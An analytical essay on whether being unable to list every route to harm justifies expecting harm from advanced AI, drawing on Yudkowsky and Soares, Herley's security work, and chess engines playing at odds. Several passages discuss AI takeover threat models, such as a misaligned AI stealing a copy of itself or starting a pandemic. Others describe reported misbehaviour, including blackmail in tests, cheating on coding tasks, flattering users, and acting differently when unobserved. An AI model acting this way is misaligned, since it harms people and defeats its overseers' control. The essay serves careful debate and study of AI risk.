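# When being unable to list every route to harm is a valid reason for concern

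## The argument and where it appears in debates about AI

The listing argument is an inference from "we cannot list every route to harm" to "harm is likely". A route is a sequence of events or actions by which a system causes harm. The argument comes up mostly in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. People rarely write it out in full. It tends to come up when a sceptic asks exactly how an AI system would kill large numbers of people, and the other side replies that nobody could list every way, since a system cleverer than its makers would find ways they never considered.

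Written out, the reasoning goes something like this:

1. An advanced AI system could cause harm by a great many routes.
2. Nobody can list all of those routes.
3. People can block only the routes that they have listed.
4. So some routes will stay open.
5. So the system will probably cause harm.

Step 3 is doubtful, because a locked door stops burglars whose plans the owner never imagined. Even if step 3 holds, step 5 does not follow from step 4. An argument is valid when true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and here steps 1 to 4 can all be true of a system that never harms anyone. Whether a route appears on someone's list does not determine how probable it is, so a route can be missing from every list and also be so unlikely that it is never taken.

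No engineer can list every way a bridge could fail. Floods can dig out foundations, ships can hit piers, suppliers can deliver the wrong steel, and any of these can combine with a heatwave and a traffic jam in ways nobody has written down. If the listing argument were valid, it would prove that most bridges fall, but most of them stand.

The same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion, that an AI system will probably turn out harmless because nobody can list every way it could do so. The two conclusions can't both be true, so the inference can't be valid in general. An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion, and adding a premise may make the argument valid.

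### Possible, not shown safe, likely

Someone who says "we can't list every route" may want the listener to accept that harm is possible, that nobody has shown the system to be safe, or that harm is likely. These conclusions need very different support, but speakers easily shift from one to another.

One credible route is enough to show that harm is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that research on specification errors (the designer gives the system a subtly wrong objective) and distributional shift (the system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained in) can establish particular failure modes but can't, on its own, establish a probability of extinction.

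Other dangerous industries usually show that a system is safe by making a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) treats such cases as something to build towards, and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. A developer might argue, for example, that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks because testers tried every relevant kind of attack and the model failed at all of them. This argument depends on the testers not having missed a relevant kind of attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends stating such assumptions in the argument as explicit "completeness claims", and offers an accompanying checklist of defeaters, or reasons for doubt. In this example, reasons for doubt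 could include that the developer hasn't allowed for attackers with undisclosed tools, or that nobody has looked beyond the risks that come to mind first.

Being unable to list every route to harm is a serious problem for a safety case that claims its list is complete. If nobody can defend that claim, the safety case fails, even though the model may be harmless. The objection does not apply to a safety case that makes no such claim.

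To claim that harm is likely, one needs a basis for estimating the probability, such as the record of similar systems or a reason to think that something will steer events towards whatever route is open. A missing safety case doesn't provide that basis, because a system that nobody has shown to be safe might carry a 1% risk of disaster or a 90% risk.

The weaker conclusions still matter. In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler, a former OpenAI employee, isn't certain of the case for doom but still calls even a 1–2% chance of everyone's death an outlandish thing to tolerate. Ordinary safety decisions also depend on residual risk, the risk left after all measures have been taken. OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* describes a procedure in which an internal group reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises the leadership on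 whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Both the group and the leadership can decide against deployment without believing that harm is more likely than not.

### Who makes the argument

Few people defend the bare argument for "harm is likely", but Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety and security researcher, comes close. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Fridman says Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will destroy human civilization at 99.99% or higher, and asks how it might happen. Yampolskiy answers that this amounts to asking how he would do it himself. He says he can recite the standard ideas (nanotechnology, synthetic biology, nuclear weapons), but a superintelligence would come up with something new, perhaps something people wouldn't recognise as a path. Fridman objects that there are only so many ways to commit mass murder, so people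 could think them through and prepare. Yampolskiy replies that human imagination sets that limit, just as squirrels planning to kill humans would never think of what humans can think of. Later he adds that "the surface you have to defend is infinite", while an attacker needs only one hole.

Even this goes beyond the bare argument. It includes an attacker that looks for the hole, and bridges face no such attacker under normal conditions. Yampolskiy also claims that humanity gets no second chance after a failure.

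Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, makes a more modest version of this argument. In a 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by Singju Post, he says there are so many ways a superintelligence could get rid of people that it is not worth speculating about which it would use. He thinks the important thing is to prevent it from ever wanting to, which he says might be hopeless but might work. The number of routes therefore supports only the conditional claim that a superintelligence could get rid of people if it wanted to. The probability of disaster depends on whether it can be kept from wanting to, which Hinton leaves open.

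The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They separate hard calls from easy calls, a distinction that also heads the book's first online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*. Adler explains that a hard call is a prediction that small changes in the world could overturn, while an easy call is a prediction of where things will end up whatever path they take. Exactly how a superintelligence would beat humanity is a hard call, but that it could do so is "a very easy call", a phrase Quirk quotes from the book in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Yudkowsky and Soares's examples include an ice cube in hot water, a lottery ticket and Stockfish, a chess program that will beat a human player with moves the player can't foresee.

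These examples work for different reasons. The ice melts because nearly all the arrangements its molecules could drift into are liquid, and the ticket loses because nearly all possible draws would make it lose. Someone can predict both outcomes without tracing any path, as long as they know these proportions. In chess, a program that picked legal moves at random would rarely win, but Stockfish wins because it selects moves that lead to winning positions. Predicting its win depends on knowing that something is selecting the moves, and what it selects them for.

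Yudkowsky had described the conditions for this kind of prediction years earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence*. A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of reaching the airport. That confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage it, and knows the city. Without knowing what the friend wants, the visitor still can't predict the turns and can no longer predict the arrival either.

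Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they need to show the same kind of knowledge about a superintelligence. Adler identifies three claims behind their conclusion: that present methods will give a superintelligence goals its makers didn't intend, that those goals will be best served without thriving humans around, and that it will be capable enough to get its way. MIRI's *The Problem* makes a similar argument, claiming that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals as persistently as Stockfish pursues a win, and that the goals would very likely be wrong ones. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments make no aggressive policy response soon. That figure depends on added premises about capability and goals, not just on there being too many routes to list. How far the chess comparison supports those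 premises is a separate question.

Reviewers challenge those premises. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to. Quirk also lists the predictions that the book treats as easy calls, one of which turned out wrong. Anyone would have predicted in 1972 that Vesna Vulović would die in her plane crash, but she survived. The book itself presents her case as a reason for hope.

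In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security outlet Lawfare, Kraus (2025) questions the capability premise, that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what people want) would succeed. Kraus holds that "intelligence is not the same as power" and points to places in the book's takeover story where people could have stopped the AI. Tighter security might have kept it from stealing a copy of itself, stricter biolabs might have kept it from starting a pandemic, and cheap language models could have read its messages for signs of plotting.

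All of Kraus's barriers block routes that somebody has thought of, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect an attack by technology that people didn't know was possible. The listing argument is therefore a fair reply to anyone who concludes from a few blocked routes that the world is safe. But Kraus asked whether the unblocked routes lead to harm, and the argument gives no reason to think they do.

Some critics reduce the case to the bare argument and then reject it. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, posted on the forum LessWrong, Zoellner compresses it to the claims that artificial general intelligence will have great power, that "Powerful systems can do unpredictable things", and that it could therefore wipe out humanity. As a summary of Yudkowsky and Soares, this leaves out the AI's goals, on which their argument mostly depends. However, it concludes only that AI could wipe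 out humanity, and the reasoning roughly supports that. Zoellner doesn't dismiss the argument entirely, but counts all arguments of this type together as one bit of evidence, which Zoellner says is enough to raise an estimate of doom from 13% to 30%. (One bit doubles the odds, which would raise 13% to only about 23%.) One commenter replied that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete, and that without detailed scenarios everybody is guessing from a base rate.

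### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The commenter's reply points to the opposite mistake, which Scott Alexander named in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. Alexander was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written on the blog Marginal Revolution that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either, and that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility, just like every other future".

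Alexander answers with the example of an alien starship, a hundred miles long, that astronomers spot on its way to Earth. Nobody has any idea what will happen, but that does not mean there is nothing to worry about. Counting the possibilities does not establish that the risk is low either. The aliens may want to trade, study us, refuel or convert us to their religion, and if only one of a hundred such possibilities is that they kill everyone, the count gives a risk of 1%. But this treats the possibilities as equally likely, and nothing makes them so. The figure also depends on how finely someone divides the scenarios, so they could get it below 0.5% just by adding more harmless ones.

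Base rates don't settle the matter either, because someone has to argue for which comparison to use. No major invention so far has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But Alexander says that each more intelligent successor species in the human line wiped out its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100%.

Alexander's objection to counting applies equally to the listing argument. Listing a thousand ways for AI to go wrong doesn't establish a probability, just as listing a hundred ways for aliens to be friendly doesn't. Cowen makes a separate point that deserves more attention than the fallacy does. Destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that hold a society together, so people who talk about the future for long enough may talk themselves into gloom. If that's right, a long list of harmful routes partly reflects which stories are easy to tell, though this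 doesn't show that the risk is small.

Alexander thinks that a statement one knows nothing about should get a 50% probability, and the commenter on Zoellner's post also starts from about one half, for lack of evidence either way. This doesn't work as a general rule, because giving 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI keeps people in something like a zoo" and "AI leaves people in charge" makes the chances add up to 150%. Alexander's own figure for extinction, 33%, comes from having thought about AI in particular. Kraus sums up the general position as "Uncertainty cuts both ways".

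### Lists that are unfinished and lists that have no end

"We cannot list every route" can mean that nobody has finished the list yet, or that nobody ever could. In computer security, the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The system's owner may use a red team, a group or program that attacks the system to find its failures before real attackers do.

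Yampolskiy calls the attack surface infinite. Socher, in *AI Safety Paradox*, instead assumes that a given system has a large but finite number of attack vectors, N, and that each costs a small amount, c, to defend against. The total cost of defense is then c × N, and a defender with a larger budget than that can defend against every vector. Socher also expects the cost of intelligence, which makes up much of c, to keep falling. On this view, the list of attack vectors is incomplete, but enough money and time will complete it.

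Even a finite list can be too long to check. A language model's only entry point may be a single text box, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, an attacker could type about 10^47 different ten-word strings into it, far more than any red team could test. The strength of the concern therefore depends on whether the defender can finish the list in practice and whether the list stays the same. Yampolskiy's systems keep learning and modifying themselves, so a list that was complete may have gaps a few days later.

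If the list is only unfinished, a critic who says "you haven't shown that it's safe" is asking for more work, and the developer can say how much remains. If the list can never be finished, more testing of the same kind won't show that it is complete, so the developer has to find an argument for safety that doesn't need the full list, or estimate the remaining risk and defend accepting it. In both situations, how probable harm is remains a separate question. For example, nobody can list every way a bridge can fail, but that doesn't make failure likely.

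## What must be added for the argument to work

The listing argument starts from what defenders don't know and ends with what will happen. Anyone who wants to connect the two has to say what might take an unlisted route and what stands in its way. That requires at least five added premises, further claims that the argument needs before its conclusion follows:

1. A capable searcher exists. A searcher is anything that looks for routes and picks those that work, such as a human attacker, a testing program or an AI system pursuing a goal.
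2. The searcher has a motive to cause the harm, or is indifferent to it.
3. Working routes are common enough for the searcher to find one.
4. The searcher gets enough attempts before someone stops it.
5. No single barrier blocks all the routes at once.

### Why the argument fails without them

If nothing is searching for a harmful route, a system can reach one only by chance, which can take extremely long. Yudkowsky gives an example in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue about computer security. A program takes in one kilobyte at a time, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Nobody could list all the bad inputs, but they are only one in 10^2,300, so a computer that received a billion random inputs every second would need about 10^2,291 seconds to hit one. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. An attacker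 who understands the program might find a bad input quickly, even though the number of bad inputs is the same.

A capable searcher that wants to avoid harm isn't a threat. Patients take the pills a family doctor prescribes, even though the doctor could kill them in more ways than they could list. Yudkowsky and Soares need to assume only that a superintelligence would be indifferent to harming people, because they expect it to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. But an indifferent searcher has no reason to prefer a harmful route unless that route serves its goals better than the harmless ones. Anyone who relies on indifference must therefore also argue that the useful routes tend to be harmful.

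Some systems have no working routes to harm, so it doesn't matter how much cleverer the attacker is than the designer, as Yudkowsky's security expert points out. In other systems a route exists but is too hard to find. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of RSA encryption. The public key and the coded message contain enough information to work out the private key, but RSA relies on attackers lacking the computing power to do so. How common routes must be for the argument to work therefore depends on how good the attacker is at finding them.

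The number of attempts matters because small chances add up. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, that chance is 63% for a thousand attempts and over 99% for five thousand. Real attempts aren't independent. The chance is higher than the formula gives if the searcher learns from its failures, and lower if defenders fix something after each failure.

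People disagree about whether defenders will get that chance with AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers get only one try, because they can test a solution only while the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and it then has to work once the AI is strong enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reject this. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they argue that AI systems will pass through a long middle stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, much as Microsoft can today. They expect people to see failures during that stage and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

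In a point-by-point answer, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. says that an AI that doesn't believe it can escape or take over may not bother to try. In that case the middle stage would produce few warnings. This reply works for an AI that judges its own strength correctly, but one that overestimates itself would try too early and give its developers the warning that Barnett and colleagues expect.

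Finally, if one barrier blocks every route, as the locked door did for the burglars, defenders don't need a list.

If all five premises hold, harm is likely. The inability to list routes contributes only the reason defenders can't stop the searcher by blocking routes one at a time. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent gets only a 33% chance that all five hold. But the premises are linked, because a more capable searcher can find rarer routes in fewer attempts, so the right figure could be much higher.

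### Nearest unblocked strategy

The best-known argument that people can't make an AI safe by blocking routes to harm one at a time is called "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose designers tell an AI system to make people happy, and it ranks every plan it can find by how much happiness the plan would produce.

1. The highest-ranked plan is to give everyone heroin.
2. The designers add a penalty for giving people heroin.
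3. The system ranks its plans again. Its goal hasn't changed, and whatever made heroin score well makes similar plans score well too. The new winner is another drug with much the same effect, which the wording of the penalty just misses.
4. The designers add a penalty for that drug as well, and for a while the system behaves acceptably.
5. The system gains new abilities, which bring new plans within reach, and one of them gets around every penalty so far.

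This prediction has three stated preconditions. First, the system must search over consequences and choose actions for their results, because then another action with the same result will do just as well. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the close substitutes. Third, the designers must lack a complete specification of what they value. With one, they could forbid everything of low value in a single instruction and would never need a patch.

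Tic-tac-toe is not rich enough for the argument to work. If a designer wants a program never to play in the centre, only eight other squares remain, so the designer can check each one and confirm that none does almost the same job as the centre while escaping the definition of "centre". Chess has far too many positions to check this way, but it fails the condition about value because programmers can define checkmate exactly and so never have to patch an engine's definition of winning.

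Something close to the predicted pattern happened in a naval wargame in the early 1980s. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed a fleet that used warships as its fuel tenders, the ships that the rules kept back from the battle. Damaged ships at the front could then swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The rules allowed this, but players had only done it in desperation. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile.

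The Eurisko example shows patches failing against a program without malice and, by today's standards, with very little intelligence. It doesn't show that the next unblocked plan will be a disaster. The organisers saw what Eurisko had done and could change the rules again the following year. The heroin story could also end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and let them edit its goals, though people who worry about this problem advise against counting on it.

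Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, contrasts this kind of patching with having a system learn from the patches. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and the owner forbids that too. The list keeps growing to cover other kinds of vase. Armstrong suggests giving the robot these patches as examples from which to infer the general rule that it shouldn't break vases. He hopes that a system with enough varied examples could also infer restrictions that nobody had written down, such as a rule against imprisoning small children. He leaves open whether a system can do this without also learning to manipulate the people who supply the examples.

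If learned patches work, a short list of bad routes can protect against many unlisted ones, so being unable to list every route doesn't mean we can't block them all. Whether patches work may depend on whether the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", so a system that favours simple rules will probably learn the one its owner wants. But if people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than any account of what they were trying to encourage, so a preference for simple rules leads the system to learn the wrong one.

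### The dispute over security mindset

Yudkowsky thinks that blocking attacks one at a time is the wrong habit in computer security too. In the MIRI dialogue, he describes a programmer who imagines ways someone might attack and adds a measure against each, which he calls "ordinary paranoia". He contrasts this with "security mindset", a term he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. Someone with security mindset also asks which assumptions the system's safety depends on, and tries to redesign the system so that it depends on fewer.

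His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid hides the file in a protected part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly can probably read both, so the second hiding place adds much less protection than it seems to, and seven keys in seven places wouldn't add much more. Someone with security mindset stops storing the passwords and keeps only a one-way hash of each, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but too hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Nothing in the file will work as a password, however a thief manages to read it.

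So one barrier covers every route that goes through the file, including those nobody has listed. The dialogue admits that the barrier doesn't cover routes that go around the file. For example, a user might choose "password" as a password, or an attacker might read the password from the computer's memory while the user is logging in.

For someone with security mindset, a list of attacks that nobody can finish is a reason to choose a design that doesn't depend on the list, such as hashing passwords or permitting only what is explicitly listed as safe. This reasoning is sound, but it only shows what to build. We can see that hashing passwords is better than hiding them without estimating how likely an attack is, and preferring hashing doesn't give us that estimate.

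Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objects to applying security mindset to the training of AI. In computer security, an attacker is thinking about how to beat the defence, but the mathematical principles behind training don't think, so they aren't adversaries. Researchers can study how often training produces a system that games its instructions and make this less frequent. Pope says they have made enormous progress, mostly by using large pretrained models. He cites work in which pretraining led the language model RoBERTa to draw the appropriate linguistic generalisation from a small set of examples instead of exploiting shortcuts in them. This result is also some evidence for Armstrong's hope about learned patches. Pope concedes that a misaligned AI, once created, would be "thinking back", and that security mindset would then be appropriate.

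*Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to fill the gap this concession leaves. It argues that developers rely on assumptions about training, such as that a system will learn one kind of behaviour from the data and not another, while trying to build something that learns better than people do. If one of these assumptions is false, a better learner is more likely to discover that, or something that follows from it, so the developers would be safer with a worse learner. They want the system to behave as if their assumptions were true, but training pushes it towards what is true. The post calls this situation adversarial, even though nobody in it wishes anyone harm.

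In the post's best example, from biology, Michael Wade repeatedly selected populations of insects for having few adults. Fertility fell in some populations, as one might have expected, but in others the insects took longer to develop, and in some they ate more of the eggs and larvae. The post also describes a hypothetical superintelligent programmer whose trainers reward good code and penalise any security hole they notice. If it writes code with a hole they can't see, they give it full marks, which teaches it to write such holes.

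A commenter on the post doubts that a system's ability to discover false assumptions is generally what makes those assumptions dangerous. A nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without understanding anything, and an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and do nothing about it.

The insects show that selection can find routes nobody asked for, even without an enemy. Training is a searcher in this sense, but it searches for whatever earns reward, which leads to harm only where the reward conflicts with people's interests. Pope wants researchers to measure how often and how badly the two conflict, and the argument from learning power doesn't establish either. Pope's objection also has a limit, since it offers no protection if training goes wrong and produces a capable system with bad goals. Developers would then face a real adversary, and any defence based on a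 list of its possible moves would be weak.

### Chess engines at a handicap

In Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison, the confidence that Stockfish will win comes from its record, not from anyone's failure to foresee its moves. It has repeatedly beaten strong players under fixed rules and with an exact definition of winning. No superintelligence has a record of contests against humanity, and nobody knows all the rules of such a contest.

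An ordinary chess game also starts with equal forces, whereas humanity would control nearly everything at the start of a conflict with AI. A fairer test gives the human player extra material. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, has played many such games, starting without one of its pieces.

In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara played Leela at knight odds, with Leela starting without a knight. Navara won six games, lost two and drew two. Leela's developers then trained a neural network specially for such games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the new version played Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, and won six games, lost one and drew seven.

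Both of those matches used fast time controls. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played Leela at knight odds with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to a result Blass (2025) quoted in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. The day after the match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then number two in the world, played nine games against the same program with about three minutes each and lost 8.5 to 0.5.

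Larger handicaps have given similar results. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world. Nakamura lost 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds, and drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen. In March 2026, grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 games against Leela, which gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Each player had three minutes plus a second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

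Humans do much better against Leela when they have more time to think. At an event in November 2025, Leela played 31 games at rook odds against humans who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and it won 18, drew eight and lost five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates from the opponents' ratings that Leela performed at a level of 2321, well short of a grandmaster. In fast games at the same odds against top grandmasters, it had performed at 2909, higher than any human's usual rating. The report estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight.

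These results support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from chess, because they show that superior skill can make up for a disadvantage most players would have thought hopeless. But this effect is limited and measurable, and it shrinks when the weaker side has time to think. A general claim that the smarter side wins leaves out the size of the handicap. A safety margin can also stop being enough as the stronger side improves. An extra knight was enough for Navara in March 2024 but not for Liang nine months later, because the developers had improved the engine in between.

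How Leela wins also matters. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these programs on his home computers, explains in the thread about the Benjamin match that searching deeper can make Leela play worse at a handicap. It finds that every move loses against perfect play, so it picks the one that holds out longest. Kaufman (2025) says Leela does best when it looks only a little further than its opponent can, so he limited it to 20,000 positions per move at knight odds and 800 at queen odds. Sadler, another grandmaster, says that at odds the best moves matter much less than creating and maintaining tension.

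So Leela wins these games because people make mistakes. Against perfect play it would have no route to victory from a lost position, however strong it was. This helps the defender little, since no human in the November event won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Leela's developers also had many practice games to tune it with, as their handicap programs had played more than a million games by December 2025, mostly at queen odds. An AI system trying to take over the world wouldn't get a million attempts, although it might learn about human mistakes in other ways.

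### Claims that no observation can refute

Anyone who says that a knight is too small a handicap in chess can test the claim by playing some games. Claims about security are harder to test. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a short proof that no observation can refute the claim that some precaution is necessary.

Let Y be the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes forever. If someone breaks into a system, people can see that it is not in Y. But they can never observe that a system is in Y, because however long it has gone without a break-in, one could still happen later.

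Suppose someone claims that precaution X is necessary, so that every system in Y has X. Refuting this would require a system that is in Y and lacks X. Nobody can observe that a system is in Y, so no observation can refute the claim. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but even that is no evidence against the claim that longer passwords are necessary. By contrast, a single successful attack refutes the claim that a precaution is *sufficient*.

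Weakening the claim to "X improves security" doesn't help much, because finding no difference between people who use X and people who don't wouldn't refute that either. Herley points out that passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Calling a system insecure because something bad *can* happen to it also fails, because nobody can observe that something can't happen.

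As a result, a new attack, or just the thought of one, can justify adding a precaution, but no observation can justify removing one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong random passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as learning the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each piece of advice made sense against some particular attack, but treating all of it as necessary produced a demand that nobody could meet.

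The claim that "a system is safe only if someone has listed every route to harm" has the form that Herley describes. Neither years of harmless operation nor any number of systems that work well without such a list can refute it. Harmless operation also can't refute "this AI will cause a catastrophe" unless the speaker gives a date. Both claims could still be true, but if they are false, people who believe them will never learn that from experience, which is a good reason to ask what else supports them.

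The best reply to Herley is that some harms are too serious to wait for. Nobody should have to sink a ship full of people to justify lifeboats. His own partial remedy allows for this. He asks people who recommend a precaution to state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference, and then to look at what happens under those conditions. "If a ship sinks, more people survive when it has lifeboats" is a claim that evidence could refute. But the conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because someone can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

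### The demand for a working demonstration

Many security researchers limit precautions more bluntly, by refusing to take a claimed flaw seriously until someone produces a proof of concept, a working demonstration that exploits it. This norm counters experts' incentive to protect their reputations by warning about everything. An expert who dismisses a flaw that later causes a disaster looks foolish, whereas people soon forget an expert who warned about a flaw that never mattered. Some critics of AI safety research see the same bias in that field and say that frightening results spread much further than reassuring ones.

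A demonstration can confirm that a flaw is real, but a system may be unsafe even if nobody can provide one. The MIRI dialogue quotes a case from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies used to send emails with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, assuming that any replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Anyone who had asked for a demonstration beforehand would have seen only a harmless oddity. The companies could easily have avoided the problem without working out how anyone might exploit it.

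How much of a route to harm someone should demonstrate depends on what they are claiming and how burdensome the precaution is. Someone who says that a particular flaw will lead to disaster should demonstrate as much of the route as they safely can, but this isn't necessary for someone proposing an easy change that makes a whole class of flaws irrelevant. Even a working demonstration doesn't show that harm is likely, since attackers may leave a real flaw alone when they have an easier way in, as Herley notes.

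Barnett and colleagues make a similar demand of Yudkowsky and Soares. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that exist before an unfriendly superintelligence, and agree that asking to see one would be unreasonable. In November 2025 they wrote that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, since many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that many goals could also lead a coworker to bring homemade cookies to the office, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in such a plan without specific evidence of it.

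The cookie example works well against the bare listing argument. Under that argument, any route that someone blocks is only one of many, and any route that nobody can name is a sign of how many there are, so nothing could count against it. The example works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, because people trust coworkers partly from having known many, almost none of whom were poisoners, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligent AI.

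Yudkowsky and Soares also cite cases of AI systems misbehaving, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues say these cases are rare and resemble human failings, not the alien drives the theory predicts. S.K. disagrees, citing GPT-4o's odd preoccupation with spirals, and adds that human drives would not be very reassuring, because ordinary people have taken part in genocide.

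S.K.'s main reply is that no known model could survive without people or take over from them, so a model would gain nothing by trying. If that's right, the absence of plots so far is little evidence against the theory and no evidence for it. A critic could fairly ask when we should expect to see evidence.

Herley's remedy suggests adding a definite condition to the claim. "AI systems will turn on us once they are strong enough" lacks one, because after any quiet period someone can say that they weren't strong enough yet. Researchers can instead test the claim that a model will act against its developers' instructions more often when it believes that nobody is watching and that it would succeed than when it believes the developers are watching. They can set up these situations in a closed environment and measure how often the model disobeys, and the result could count against either side.

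## What probability theory says about unlisted routes

A long list of routes can come with a low probability of harm, and a short list with a high one. If route i leads to harm with probability p_i, and the routes are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of them leads to harm is

P(harm) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i).

Here 1 − p_i is the chance that route i causes no harm, and ∏ means multiplying these chances together for all the routes. The chance of harm from at least one route is never higher than the sum of the p_i, even when the routes aren't independent.

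### Why the number of routes doesn't settle the matter

If a thousand independent routes each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 0.1%. If the same thousand routes each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is about 63%.

The chance of harm can be small even if there are infinitely many routes to it. Suppose the first route has a probability of 0.05% and each later route is half as likely as the one before. The probabilities add up to 0.1%, so the chance of harm is at most 0.1%, even though nobody could finish listing the routes.

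Other endless lists make harm certain. This happens if the routes are independent and their probabilities are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 3,000 and so on, because the sum of the probabilities grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the first 10^300 routes together give less than a 50% chance of harm. Yampolskiy's claim that the attack surface is infinite therefore doesn't show that harm is likely. He would also need to say how quickly the probabilities shrink as the routes get more far-fetched.

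The chance of harm also depends on how the routes are connected. The 63% figure for a thousand routes at one in a thousand each assumes that the routes are independent. If they all depend on an attacker getting the same password, and all work once the attacker has it, the chance of harm is only 0.1%. If no two of them can happen together, it is 100%. Someone who knows only the thousand separate probabilities can't tell which of these figures is right.

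### Treating the missing list as evidence

The fact that nobody can list a system's routes to harm might still be a clue that the system is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the size of the clue. Write D for "the system will cause serious harm" and U for "nobody can list its routes to harm". Then

P(D | U) = P(U | D) × P(D) / [P(U | D) × P(D) + P(U | not D) × P(not D)].

Imagine 2,000 systems, of which 100 (5%) are dangerous and 1,900 are safe. Assume nobody can list every route to harm for any dangerous system. If the same is true of 95% of the safe ones, then 1,805 safe systems and 100 dangerous ones lack a complete list. Someone who learns that a system lacks a complete list should raise their estimate of danger from 5% to 100 in 1,905, or about 5.2%. If only 20% of the safe systems lacked one, that would be 380 systems, and the estimate would rise to 100 in 480, or about 21%.

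A missing list would make danger more likely than not only if fewer than 100 of the 1,900 safe systems, or about 5%, also lacked one. That seems far too low for complicated technology. Most bridges, airliners and hospitals are safe without such a list, so for systems of this kind its absence is hardly evidence of danger.

Someone worried about superintelligence could answer that bridges are the wrong comparison, and that we should ask how many safe systems *cleverer than their makers* would lack a complete list of routes to harm. There are no such systems to count, so 95% and 20% are both guesses. The listing argument therefore depends on a guess about safe superintelligences that its supporters rarely mention.

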